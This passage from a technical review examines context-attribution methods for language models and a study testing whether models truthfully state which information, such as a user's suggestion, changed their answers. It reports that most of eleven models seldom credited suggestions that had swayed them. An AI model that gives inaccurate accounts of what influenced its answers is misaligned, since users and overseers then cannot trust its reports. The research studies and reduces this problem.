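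After fine-tuning, scores from the three removal methods, AttriBoT, ContextCite and TracLLM, were generally lower. Scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations, changed only slightly. The rankings changed a great deal for all four methods. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3, so the lowest agreement was close to chance.

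Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned. That is reasonable for a method that finds supporting evidence, but a measure of dependence should fall when the model no longer needs the passage. The low agreement may also have other causes, since fine-tuning changes a model in many ways and small effects are hard to rank. Fine-tuning the same models on unrelated documents would show how much of the change comes from learning the contents of the passages.

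They also tried using the scores to identify which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. For AttriBoT, they assumed a passage came from those documents if its share of the total score was below average. None of the methods did much better than guessing, with the best getting 52% correct. This is not surprising, because the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so removing either kind of passage may have had little effect.

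*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in telling whether a claim came from a passage or from the model's memory. For a random pair with one claim of each kind, a perfect score would always rank the claim from the passage higher, and a useless score would do so half the time. Across six models, leave-one-out scores ranked it higher 54% to 67% of the time, and removing all the passages together did so 62% to 75% of the time. ContextCite, tested on one model, used more computation but did no better, with 64 random removals giving 51% compared with 54% for leave-one-out. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same claim from its memory or from another passage.

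### Asking the model what it relied on

It would be simpler if a model could say which information its answer depended on. Zhou and colleagues compared such statements with the results of removal. They looked at pieces of information that each point to a known answer, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is Paris. They classified each piece by the model's original answer and its four new answers without the piece:

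- The piece is *influential* if the model's original answer matches it and at most one of the four new answers does.
- It is *non-influential* if the original answer doesn't match it, or if at least three of the new answers do.
- If the original answer and exactly two of the new answers match it, they leave it out of the results.

This definition counts only one kind of effect, so it treats a wrong suggestion as non-influential if the model switches to an answer other than the suggested one. It can also miss the influence of pieces of information that repeat each other. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with several pieces of information, but those pieces pointed to different answers.

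They asked eleven leading models 1,708 questions, once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. The prompt told each model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on. They scored these lines by *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates: how often the model credits an influential suggestion and how often it doesn't credit a non-influential one. Guessing gives 0.50.

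The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them rarely credited the user's suggestion even when it had changed their answer. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, credited it in 10% of influential cases. GPT-5 mini credited it too often, in 71% of influential cases but also in 65% of non-influential ones. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, crediting the suggestion in 55% of influential cases and 23% of non-influential ones.

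### Training on the measured answer

Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models to make more accurate statements, using a method they call CREDIT. They collected a model's own responses to questions that came with one of four kinds of information: a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. They measured whether the information was influential and rewrote only the final line to match. For an influential suggestion, the new line named it and added that the model would not have given this answer without it. For a non-influential one, the line said "none". They fine-tuned the model on these corrected responses and tested it on new questions. The table gives balanced accuracy for user suggestions:

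| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers that match the suggestion, before | Answers that match the suggestion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The last two columns are the harder test. A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76 to 0.89 over all answers, because a model rarely gives the suggested wrong answer without the suggestion. Among answers that match the suggestion, this rule can't do better than guessing, but the trained models often predicted correctly whether they would have given the same answer without it.

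The corrected labels were essential. When the researchers shuffled them among the training examples, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50. When they trained the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning instead of its final line, the reasoning reached 0.74, but the final line, which is what a user sees, stayed at 0.50.

The improvement extended to some kinds of information that were not in the training data. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

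| Kind of information | Used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Passage arguing for a wrong answer | Yes, but with other passages | 0.66 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Answer in a tag attached to the question | No | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Suggestion from a user who claims to be an expert | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Answer in the system prompt (the operator's instructions) | No | 0.62 | 0.63 |

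Training only on user suggestions made the model worse with other kinds of prompt content. Its balanced accuracy for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to attribute influence either to the user or to nothing.

The trained model still made mistakes in about one response in six. When asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without a suggestion. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and stated it had relied on nothing. In the opposite kind of mistake, it credited a user's suggestion for the number of houses in a game of Monopoly, although it gave the same number all four times without the suggestion. The researchers examined 50 mistakes of this second kind, and in 48 the model had credited information it didn't need.

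These statements don't show that a model can observe its own computation. A separate classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer could also predict influence fairly well, so a trained model may have learned which questions it tends to be unsure about. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim only that the statements are accurate.

Running the model again is still the better test when it is possible. A single new answer without the suggestion reproduced the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is somewhat too high because that answer was one of the four that determined the label. The statements are more useful when someone sees only one response or when removal is difficult, as with a tool result in the middle of an agent's work. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the statements by running the model again.

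### Deleting text or replacing it

Deleting a source can change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. The score then reflects both the loss of the second sentence and the changed meaning of the third.

Replacing the text with something similar keeps the prompt fluent and about the same length, but the result then depends on the replacement. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) measured this dependence in *RIFT*, using models with up to 4 billion parameters and prompts that were either artificial lists of facts or Wikipedia paragraphs. They chose 12 words in each prompt, replaced one word at a time with a random word of the same kind, and recorded the change in the model's preference for its original answer, then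 repeated this with different random replacements.

Across nine sets of 64 prompts, the word rankings from the two rounds of replacement had an average Spearman correlation of 0.59 to 0.71, so a word's measured influence depended partly on which word replaced it. The rankings agreed less for words with small effects. In the Wikipedia paragraphs, the correlation was about 0.43 when the answer and the words shared with the question were excluded.

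Averaging over several replacements makes the ranking more stable. If the rankings from two single replacements agree at 0.65, the usual formula for the reliability of an average predicts that rankings from two averages of five would agree at about 0.90. Jin and colleagues replaced only single words in prompts of about 300 tokens or fewer, so agreement could be higher or lower for whole passages.

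How text is removed can also change which attribution method appears best. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared four ways of removing words: replacing them with fluent text written by another model, deleting them, replacing them with meaningless symbols, and blocking the model's attention to them. The ranking of attribution methods was consistent when the replacements were fluent but differed significantly with the other three approaches.

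Deleting a passage shows what the model would do without it, while replacing it shows what the model would do with different content in its place. The difference matters most when the model can already answer correctly without the passage. Zhou and colleagues found 341 questions that Qwen3-8B usually answered correctly without a suggestion. A correct suggestion was never influential for these questions, because the model gave the same answer when they deleted it. But when they suggested a wrong answer, the model got 64 of the 341 questions wrong, and the suggestion was influential in 37 of those cases. If they had only deleted correct suggestions, the model would have seemed to ignore the user on these questions.
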